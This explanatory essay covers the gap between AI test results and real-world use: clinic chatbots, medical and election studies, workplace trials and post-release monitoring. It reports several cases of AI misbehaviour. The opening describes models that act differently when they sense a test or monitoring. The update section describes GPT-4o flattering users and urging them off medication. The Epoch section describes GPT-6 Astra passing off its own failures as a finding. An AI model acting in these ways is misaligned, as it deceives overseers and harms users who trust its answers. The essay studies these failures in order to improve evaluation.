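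Hua and colleagues knew how their model behaved outside tests because they had trained it to behave that way, but nobody knows this in advance about a commercial model. Suppressing a feature such as "suspicious content" might also make a model less cautious in general, and the tester would mistake that change for an effect of the model no longer recognising the test. Many outside evaluators also lack the access they would need to suppress features.

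### Comparing the test with real use

The West Virginia researchers used the most direct check by measuring the same thing on the road. Hsu and Arnesen applied this check to AI in their comparison, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use.

The comparison works only if the two sets of situations are similar. If the real tasks are easier, a model will look better in use for reasons unrelated to test awareness. The developer also has to detect failures in real use, where no one has planted a known temptation or prepared a correct answer.

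A model may also suspect that it is being monitored in real use. Volkswagen's software could not detect the portable equipment, so the road measurements showed how the cars normally ran. But a model that behaves well only when it believes someone will check its work could do as well in the conversations a developer monitors as it does in tests, while behaving worse wherever it expects no one to look.

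## Why results change with the setting of use

A model that behaves the same way in testing and in use can still give worse results in use, because the people, questions and surroundings are different. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on written medical cases, and a clinic wants to put it on its website for patients. At least eight things may change.

| What changes | In the test | On the clinic's website |
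|---|---|---|
| Users | Testers who know what information the system needs | Patients who may not know which symptoms matter |
| Wording | Complete case descriptions | Short messages with details missing |
| Language | Mostly English | Whatever the patients speak |
| Tools | None, or a web search | The clinic's appointment system |
| Instructions | The developer's | The developer's plus the clinic's |
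| Workflow | A grader scores the answer | A patient reads the answer and decides what to do |
| Stakes | A mistake lowers the score | A mistake may keep a very ill person at home |
| Share of hard cases | The test's makers choose it | It depends on who visits the website |

Higher stakes may not change the error rate, but they lower the rate the clinic can accept. The other changes can affect the error rate itself.

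### The same errors with a different mix of cases

Suppose a system answers 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones correctly. If a share h of the questions is hard, then:

overall accuracy = 0.98(1 − h) + 0.70h = 0.98 − 0.28h

On a test where 10% of the questions are hard, the system answers 95.2% correctly. In a service where half the questions are hard, the same system answers 84% correctly, so its error rate more than triples, from 4.8% to 16%.

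The mix of easy and hard questions can also change which of two systems is better. Suppose system A answers 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while system B answers 95% and 80% correctly. If 10% of the questions are hard, A scores 95.1% overall and B scores 93.5%. If 40% are hard, B scores 89% and A scores 83.4%. They tie when one question in six is hard.

A deployer can do this calculation for its own mix of cases if the developer publishes results for each type, but not from an overall score alone. The calculation also assumes that accuracy on each type stays the same. If patients describe easy cases badly, the 98% no longer applies.

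Some groups of users have more hard questions than others. CDT (2024), an American digital rights group, tested five chatbots on 77 questions about voting with a disability, which has even more complex rules than voting in general. It found that 61% of the answers fell short in at least one way and over a third contained incorrect information. Average accuracy across all voters would be a poor guide to the accuracy of answers for voters with disabilities.

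The share of a system's alarms that are correct also depends on how many patients are ill. Suppose a system flags 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so 79% of alarms are correct. If only 20 are ill, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 16% are correct. Staff who keep answering false alarms may start to ignore them all.

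### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent check of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUROC there was 0.63. At the hospital's alarm threshold, the model missed 67% of the stays in which patients had sepsis, yet it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. About 12% of the alarms were correct.

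Part of the explanation is that patients developed sepsis in only 7% of the stays. If they had developed it in 30% of stays, with the same error rates, about 45% of the alarms would have been correct. But the AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is, so the low rate of sepsis cannot by itself explain the fall to 0.63. Michigan's patients may also have been different in other ways, or Epic and the researchers may have defined the start of sepsis differently.

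A hospital also needs to know what the alarm adds to its doctors' judgement. Of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### People using chatbots for medical decisions

The sepsis model reads hospital records, while a chatbot depends on what people tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the effect of this dependence in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers.

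Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to one of four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

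When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

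The transcripts show where the chatbot groups lost the right answer.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one while talking to a person | Person named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Below 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Below 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Below 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

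The rest of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that people listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so people did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. In roughly half or more of the conversations where a relevant condition came up, the person left it out of their final answer.

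Tests without human participants would not have revealed this. The researchers gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also had an AI model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results in each scenario were unrelated to how well real people named conditions there, and only weakly predicted how well people chose an action.

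The percentages describe models that people used between August and October 2024, so they can't be assumed to hold for a current chatbot. A newer model might ask better questions and give one clear recommendation. The scenarios were also limited to common conditions, and the participants were playing a part, without a real patient's pain or fear. Exam scores did not predict the gap, so only another trial with people, and not a higher exam score, could show that a newer model has closed it.

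### Which version of the chatbot gave the wrong answer?

Everybody agreed on which models the researchers had tested in the medical trial, but this was disputed in a study of voting information. For that study, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots on behalf of a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). McQue (2026) reported on the study for the American radio network NPR the day before the midterm elections, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

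Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's findings. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, which other companies use to build products, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had checked Claude's answers through the developer interface against those on the website and found them comparable.

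Anthropic's objection is plausible, because a chatbot's website can add instructions and sources that the underlying model lacks. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says, for example, that by 20 October ChatGPT in the United States included registration deadlines and polling places compiled with election officials. A similar problem arose in 2024, when experts tested five models through developer interfaces. They acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the answers can differ from those on the websites. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* notes that the testers had already finished when Anthropic announced a pop-up directing Claude's users to a voting website.

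But even if the safeguards were inactive, turning them on might not have changed the answers. IFPG's comparison is the right kind of check, and its result favours IFPG. The most convincing version would put every question to both interfaces on the same day and publish the paired answers. If the website turned out to be more accurate, the original result would not support a claim about the website, but it would still matter to a company that builds a voting guide on the developer interface.

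The account and language used can affect results, as can the interface. States United's *AI and Elections* compared a free ChatGPT account, Google AI in a private browsing session, and Google AI on an account with a history of browsing election-sceptic material. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) looked for differences in results between languages.

Results also depend on which questions are asked. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The October figure is less than half that, but it comes from a different set of chatbots and covers only voting logistics, so the difference does not show that chatbots improved over the summer.

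A small test by NPR also showed the effect of wording. Five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was "in a hurry", four of them gave lists of candidates to voters with liberal or conservative views. OpenAI objected that most voters do not use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said that in one week in September, users asked who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Both replies are about how often voters get such lists, but a few counterexamples are enough to disprove a claim that the chatbots refuse to recommend candidates.

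### Testing AI on an organisation's own work

An employer can avoid some of these differences by testing a system on the work it wants done. Epoch AI, which also runs benchmarks, did this in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task, without help.

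The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its human staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

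Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fell short. Ranking at the top of the index therefore did not mean that a model could do Epoch's work.

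Eleven tasks from one small organisation are weak evidence about other workplaces, and the graders were judging possible replacements for themselves and their colleagues. The 65% also leaves out a basic chart-making task that Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. Epoch now partly automates that work. The test measured how the models worked without help, so showing that they make Epoch's staff faster would require a test in which staff use them.

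### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

Some claims do hold in use, and the most successful tend to be narrow. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It leaves visible signs in photographs of the back of the eye, and eye specialists have an agreed way of grading them. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google tested a system on 9,963 such photographs. At one setting, it detected 90.3% of the cases that needed referral and cleared 98.1% of the others.

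*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses this result as an example of a well-supported claim. The system had to detect a defined disease that is visible in photographs, and researchers compared its answers with specialists' grades. This evidence supports a claim about detecting the disease in photographs, but it does not show that a clinic can rely on the system for referral or treatment decisions, because that depends on the clinic's patients, cameras and staff.

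The makers of another system, IDx-DR, tested that next step. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites, the clinics' own staff took the photographs after a short training course. The system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients. In 2018 the American regulator authorised it to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of the eye disease, a use that closely matched the trial. The system gives staff one of two instructions, either to refer the patient to a specialist or to screen again in a year, which leaves less room for misunderstanding than a conversation about symptoms.

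Even this task can go wrong without such a match. When Google tried its system in clinics in Thailand, nurses often had to take photographs in poorly lit rooms, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Patients whose images were rejected might have to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy.

### How to carry a claim to a new setting

The clinic with the website chatbot can work through four steps.

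1. **List the differences.** The developer describes the users, questions, languages, tools and instructions in its test, and the clinic describes its own. Differences that could plausibly change the result or the harm from a mistake go on to the next step.
2. **Test those differences.** The clinic could put the same cases to the system as complete descriptions and in patients' own words, or in English and in Polish. Changing one thing at a time shows what causes a drop. A final test should combine the changes, because a system that copes with Polish and with vague descriptions may fail on vague descriptions in Polish.
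3. **Run a local trial.** The system can first answer real questions without patients seeing the answers, while a nurse checks them. This shows how it handles local cases but not what patients do with its advice, which is where much of the loss occurred in the medical trial. The clinic therefore also needs a small supervised trial with patients, compared with the service they have now.
4. **Narrow the claim where the evidence stops.** If only English-speaking adults with common complaints took part, the claim should cover only them, and a nurse should handle everyone else.

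Mukundan and colleagues propose recording this reasoning in a "Validity Case", which sets out a specific claim, the evidence for it and the uses it permits. If the evidence fails, the organisation narrows the use, collects more evidence or withdraws the claim, and may have to reconsider decisions it has already made.

A chatbot that only gives the clinic's opening hours needs just a short check, while one that tells patients whether to call an ambulance needs all four steps.

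The developer is responsible for reporting what only it knows: which version it tested, which safeguards were on, how accuracy varied between types of case, and which groups it left out. It should also tell deployers when it changes the system. The deployer is responsible for finding out who its users are, running the local trial and deciding whether to go ahead. If the deployer adds its own instructions or documents, it also has to test their effect, because the developer's results do not cover them.

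A small clinic may struggle to do its share of the testing. By the rule of three, a system that gives no dangerous advice in 300 conversations could still have a failure rate of up to 1%. A clinic with 50 conversations a week would need six weeks to collect that many. Six clinics of that size could do it in one week by pooling their results, provided their patients and procedures are alike. The clinic could also agree to buy the system only if the developer runs a trial.

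## What developers measure after release

A local trial shows how a chatbot performs with one clinic's patients over a few weeks. Afterwards, the developer may change the chatbot, or patients may start asking it different things. Developers and deployers have seven main ways to check whether the trial results still hold.

| Method | Data | Decision it informs | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Failures and complaints among the first users | Whether to widen access, wait or withdraw | Harms that are rare, slow or confined to other users |
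| Live comparison | Ratings and behaviour of users randomly given the old or new version | Which version to keep | Anything the ratings do not capture |
| Conversation sampling | Real conversations, sorted by an AI classifier | What to fix and which new tests to write | What users did afterwards |
| Repeated fixed tests | Scores on the same questions over time | Whether to reverse an update | Uses that the questions leave out |
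| User reports | Complaints about particular experiences | What to investigate, and for which users | People who do not notice a harm or do not report it |
| Incident reports | Serious cases, often from the news | Whether a new kind of harm needs a response | How often the harm occurs |
| Studies of effects on people | Users' health, work or habits over months | Whether to redesign or restrict the product | Results arrive late and may concern an old version |

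### Staged release and live comparison

In a staged release, the developer might give a new version to 1% of users, then to 10%, then to everyone. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, suggests starting with silent trials for health products, in which nobody acts on the system's answers.

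Each stage needs a stopping rule, which fixes in advance what result will halt the release, who will act on it and how they will restore the old version. Without such a rule, staff who are keen to launch can explain away a bad result.

The size of a rollout stage determines which failures it can reveal. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have a million a day at the 1% stage. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times on the first day, and the developer could stop the rollout before it was happening a thousand times a day. Some harms, such as emotional dependence, build up too slowly to show in a day, so developers hold each stage for a set time, called a soak period. The first users should also be a random sample, because people who volunteer for early access tend to be enthusiasts.

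In a live comparison, or A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one over the same period. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, as in a controlled trial. With 100,000 users in each group, the developer can measure a difference in the share of satisfied users to within about half a percentage point. The test is this precise only about what the developer records. That is usually ratings, preferences between two answers and how much people use the product, all of which a chatbot could improve by flattering its users.

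### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

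The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI reviewed the model in four ways before the full release:

- It ran standard question sets on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
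- It ran safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users but also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- Experts on its staff spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- It ran a live comparison with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version.

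None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI's rules for its models also discourage sycophancy, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that they have an entire section on it.

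OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, despite its experts' unease. It later called this "the wrong call". The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the comparison.

OpenAI monitored early use over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

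OpenAI lists user feedback as one of several signals that revealed the problem. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) give more credit to the public, who had posted many examples on social media, including some in which the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication. It is unclear from OpenAI's account how much these posts mattered.

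A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it would have prevented the full launch only if someone had been measuring sycophancy or reading the complaints. The small live comparison was already a limited release, and its results supported going ahead. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

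OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence is experts' judgement. It also planned to let some users opt in to early testing and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected few people to notice.

### Sampling real conversations

Developers can look for problems in users' conversations with the system. Anthropic's Clio uses an algorithm to group similar conversations, and Claude then labels each group. Because nobody has to choose the categories beforehand, the developer can discover uses it had not thought of. A classifier that detects one known problem is better for estimating how often that problem occurs.

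Measuring rare problems requires large samples. The "calculator hacking" that OpenAI failed to forecast for GPT-5.4 occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, so a random sample of 10,000 replies would contain about three or four cases. A developer can search for suspicious conversations, but it still needs a separate random sample to estimate the overall rate.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes a trade-off between protecting users' privacy and monitoring in detail. If a developer hides every group of conversations with fewer than 1,000 users, for example, it protects those users but also hides any harm that affects only them. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, since times and details of activity can identify a person.

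Transcripts also do not show what users do after a conversation. A developer may see that a patient received bad advice but not learn whether the patient followed it. Developers often cannot tell what a user intended either. For example, a question about a poison could come from a novelist or from someone planning to use it.

### Repeating the same tests

Running a fixed set of questions after every update and at regular intervals can reveal unintended changes. In August 2025, Anthropic changed the software that runs its models for users, and for 56.5 hours Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. A customer who retested only when the version number changed would have missed this fault.

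Repeated tests can fail too, as Anthropic found in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. LeadDev lists three changes that made the tool worse:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" to make the tool faster.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The change should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour. As Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, explains, the bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful.
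- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between uses of its tools. It withdrew this four days later.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

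The reasons, according to InfoQ (2026), were that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the tool from the public, the bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality caused by the new instruction. By Miller's formula, reliably detecting a drop of 3 points could take nearly 1,000 independent questions. More questions could have revealed the bug only if some were asked after resuming an idle session. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public build, run broader tests after every change to the system prompt, and release changes gradually with soak periods.

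### Detecting a change without constant false alarms

Many organisations do not plan this kind of monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA, the American medical regulator, had a plan for surveillance after release. The review examined what had been reported about the tools, so some makers may have had unpublished plans.

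Dolin and colleagues write about models that make predictions, such as the Epic sepsis model, and leave out chatbots. They distinguish three ways a model's surroundings can change. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because a hospital starts to admit older patients. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter. In concept drift, the same inputs start to predict different outcomes, perhaps because doctors have adopted a new treatment.

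One proposal is to test first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, and finally which patients are affected. Comparing inputs is easy because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged, so staff also have to compare some predictions with what happened to the patients. Those outcomes are often expensive to collect or arrive late, and sometimes they are never available.

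An average can hide a serious decline. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91% for 95% of patients and falls from 90% to 70% for the rest, overall accuracy is still almost exactly 90%.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose a hospital tests for a decline every week, and each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the weekly samples are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

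One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 checks, so that each has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. This limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole year to 5%, but real problems take longer to detect. Suppose the normal error rate is 5%, and staff review 400 random cases a week. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, the alarm sounds when the week's error rate exceeds about 6.8%. With the stricter limit, it sounds above 8.4%. If the true error rate rises to 7%, the average wait for an alarm increases from about two weeks to seven.

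Combining evidence across weeks works better than judging each week alone. In a CUSUM chart, a method from factory quality control, staff keep a running total of how far each week's error rate is above or below a chosen level, adding when it is above and subtracting when it is below. They reset the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and investigate when it passes a limit. Several slightly bad weeks can then raise an alarm even if none would alone. Staff set the limit according to how often they can tolerate a false alarm.

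### How individual reports become evidence about a group

One person's complaint rarely shows whether a system treats a whole group badly. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) compare each group's share of reports with its share of users. If every harmed person were equally likely to complain, a group that made up 20% of users and 35% of reports would be harmed at 1.75 times the average rate.

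People differ in how readily they complain, however. The number of reports from a group depends on how many members it has, how often they come to harm and how many reports each harm produces. It follows that:

share of reports/share of users = relative harm × relative reporting

Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm, divided by the average for all users. An analyst who is confident that no group's relative reporting exceeds 1.25 can conclude that the group in the example suffers at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average rate of harm.

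Uneven reporting can also hide harm. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users and suffers 1.5 times the average harm, but reports each harm only half as often as average. It will send in 15% of the reports and look safer than everyone else. This could happen to people who do not speak the language of the complaint form or do not know the form exists. An analyst cannot tell from the reports alone how readily a group reports, and needs another source, such as a survey of a random sample of users.

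Because reports arrive one at a time and someone may check the totals every day, Dai and colleagues use a test that works like a series of bets. Suppose an analyst wants an alarm if the group with 20% of users sends more than 30% of the reports. The analyst starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.7 for each report from the group and by 0.7 for each report from anyone else. If the group's true share is exactly 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches the alarm level of 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. If the group's true share is 50%, the score will usually pass 20 within a few dozen reports. To keep the same limit on false alarms while watching 29 groups at once, the analyst would raise the alarm level to 29 × 20 = 580, which takes only about twice as many reports to reach.

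The researchers applied a version of this test, with bets that adjust as reports arrive, to American reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, looked for any with more than twice its expected share, and allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm. The test would have flagged men aged 18–29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12–17 on 8 May, after 241. The researchers ran it in hindsight, when they already knew to look for myocarditis. In 2021, they would have had to learn that from doctors' published case studies.

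In their later paper, Dai, Raji and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting as a general way to evaluate AI systems. People report their experiences with one particular system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. Combining the reports matters because a complaints system can resolve individual cases without correcting their common cause. For example, an American financial regulator passes each consumer's complaint to the bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no wider enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns.

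A developer that runs its own reporting system can match reports to recent updates and fix the fault, but it can also ignore them. A hospital can collect its doctors' complaints about an AI note-taking tool and press the supplier to improve it. An outside group can apply public or legal pressure, but it has less information and often relies on temporary funding. Whoever runs the system has to allow for organised campaigns of false reports. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute for a reporting system. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that most people ignore them and that those who answer tend to be unhappy.

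### Incidents and effects on people

Incident databases collect serious cases involving many AI systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one that gathers news stories from around the world. Developers and regulators can use these databases to learn about kinds of harm they had not considered. But the databases depend on what journalists cover, and Rao and colleagues note that each has its own criteria. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore reflect more harm, more use or more press attention.

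Social media has a similar bias. Sycophancy affected nearly everyone who used the updated GPT-4o, and the examples were often funny or alarming, so they spread quickly. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long use of ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun weeks before the April update, so reversing the update could not fully resolve them. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI responded quickly to sycophancy, but that there was no comparable public response to the delusions. They suggest that individual stories are less persuasive as evidence of a pattern.

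To find out whether a chatbot causes such harm, researchers have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who use it less or not at all, because heavy users may have been lonelier or more unwell to begin with. Random assignment would deal with this, but few people would accept being kept off a popular product for a year. In health care, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would like monitoring to extend to patients' outcomes, but this would require linking the developer's records of conversations to the hospital's medical records. The developer may have replaced the model by the time a study ends, although the results can still show which effects to measure in the next one.

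### When to test again

Developers and deployers should decide before release which events will lead to a new test. The failures above suggest at least these:

- **A change to the system.** This includes further training, a new system prompt, a new tool or memory feature, different safeguards, different default settings and new software for running the model.
- **Several small changes at once.** The changes in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial one at a time, so testers need to test the combination that users will receive.
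- **A change in use.** Examples are a new group of users, a new language or a purpose that the original test left out.
- **A change in what counts as correct.** New medical guidelines can make an unchanged system's answers wrong.
- **A warning from monitoring.** A statistical alarm, a group of similar reports or one serious incident may be enough.
- **The passage of time.** A scheduled test can reveal changes that nobody announced, such as an update by a supplier.

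Developers can limit the new test to what the event could have affected. After a change to the system prompt, for example, they might repeat tests of behaviour and safeguards but not a biology trial that used a version with no system prompt. Someone also needs the authority to restrict or withdraw the system if the result is bad. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what to do once monitoring found something unusual.

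### Planning logs and denominators before release

If users file 20 complaints about a system in March and 40 in April, the system may have become worse, or twice as many people may have used it. To tell which, the developer needs a denominator, a count of the conversations or users that could have produced a complaint. It also needs these counts for each group of users to compare the group's share of complaints with its share of users.

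Logs should also record which version of the model, system prompt, settings and software produced each answer. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in ten and raises its failure rate from 5% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to 5.5%, and staff would have to check about 12,000 random conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the logs identify the affected conversations, staff need to check only about 150 from that group. Such records also let investigators separate the effects of several changes that reach different users at different times, as happened in Claude Code.

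A developer cannot later recover information that it never recorded or has deleted. To assess a change, it also needs a baseline from before the change and a definition of failure that it chose before seeing the results. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The tool's developer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for both groups. The two sides had chosen different definitions of fairness, so more data would not have resolved their dispute.

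Keeping every conversation forever would create privacy risks. Counts of conversations by version, language and type of use are much less sensitive than the text, so a developer can keep them longer, provided the groups are large enough to conceal individuals.

### What outsiders can learn without the developer's data

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that outside researchers can usually see only what a system produces in response to their own inputs, while the developer can inspect the model, its training and its use. Outsiders can still detect changes in a public system without the developer's cooperation by sending it the same questions every week, but this reveals little about what other people ask or what happens to them.

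Users can also share their own records. For Mozilla's RegretsReporter project in 2020 and 2021, volunteers installed a browser extension and reported YouTube videos that they regretted watching. The project found that YouTube's recommendations led to a disproportionate share of these videos and that people in non-English-speaking countries were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result. In the Claude Code case, according to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses and found that Claude's behaviour had changed. Session files are detailed enough to reveal such a change, but the users who supply them may not be typical.

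Public posts are easier to obtain. Dai and colleagues analysed the ChatGPT forum on Reddit and found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted the trend almost as it happened, but they could not have told what share of all users it represented or whether the new model had caused it, because people who post on a forum differ from those who do not.

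Each of these methods can show that a failure exists, and some can show that it is becoming more common among the people studied. To estimate how common it is among all users, outsiders need total counts of users and conversations, which only the developer has. A developer could publish these counts monthly by country, language and version without releasing transcripts, and outside researchers could compare them with the reports they collect.

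## What field records can prove: the case of driverless cars

Driverless taxis are among the few AI systems whose total use outsiders can count. Miles driven measure their exposure, which is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Crashes usually leave damage, American operators have to report them to the government, and detailed statistics on human drivers are available for comparison. Yet researchers have concluded both that one company's cars crash four times as often as human drivers and that they crash much less often.

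### Three sources of driving data

California has required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and every disengagement, meaning each time the car's software hands over control or the test driver takes it. The reports are meant to give the state a record of each company's testing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the state does not present them as a way to compare companies. A company could lower its disengagement rate by choosing quiet roads or telling its drivers to intervene less, without making the car safer. The reports also left out testing in other states and in simulation. California has since widened its reporting rules, so older and newer figures may not be comparable.

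The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, has collected crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order, mainly to spot dangerous faults. As the order stood in 2023, a company had to report any crash on a public road that caused injury or property damage if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so a company with ten times as many cars may look ten times as dangerous.

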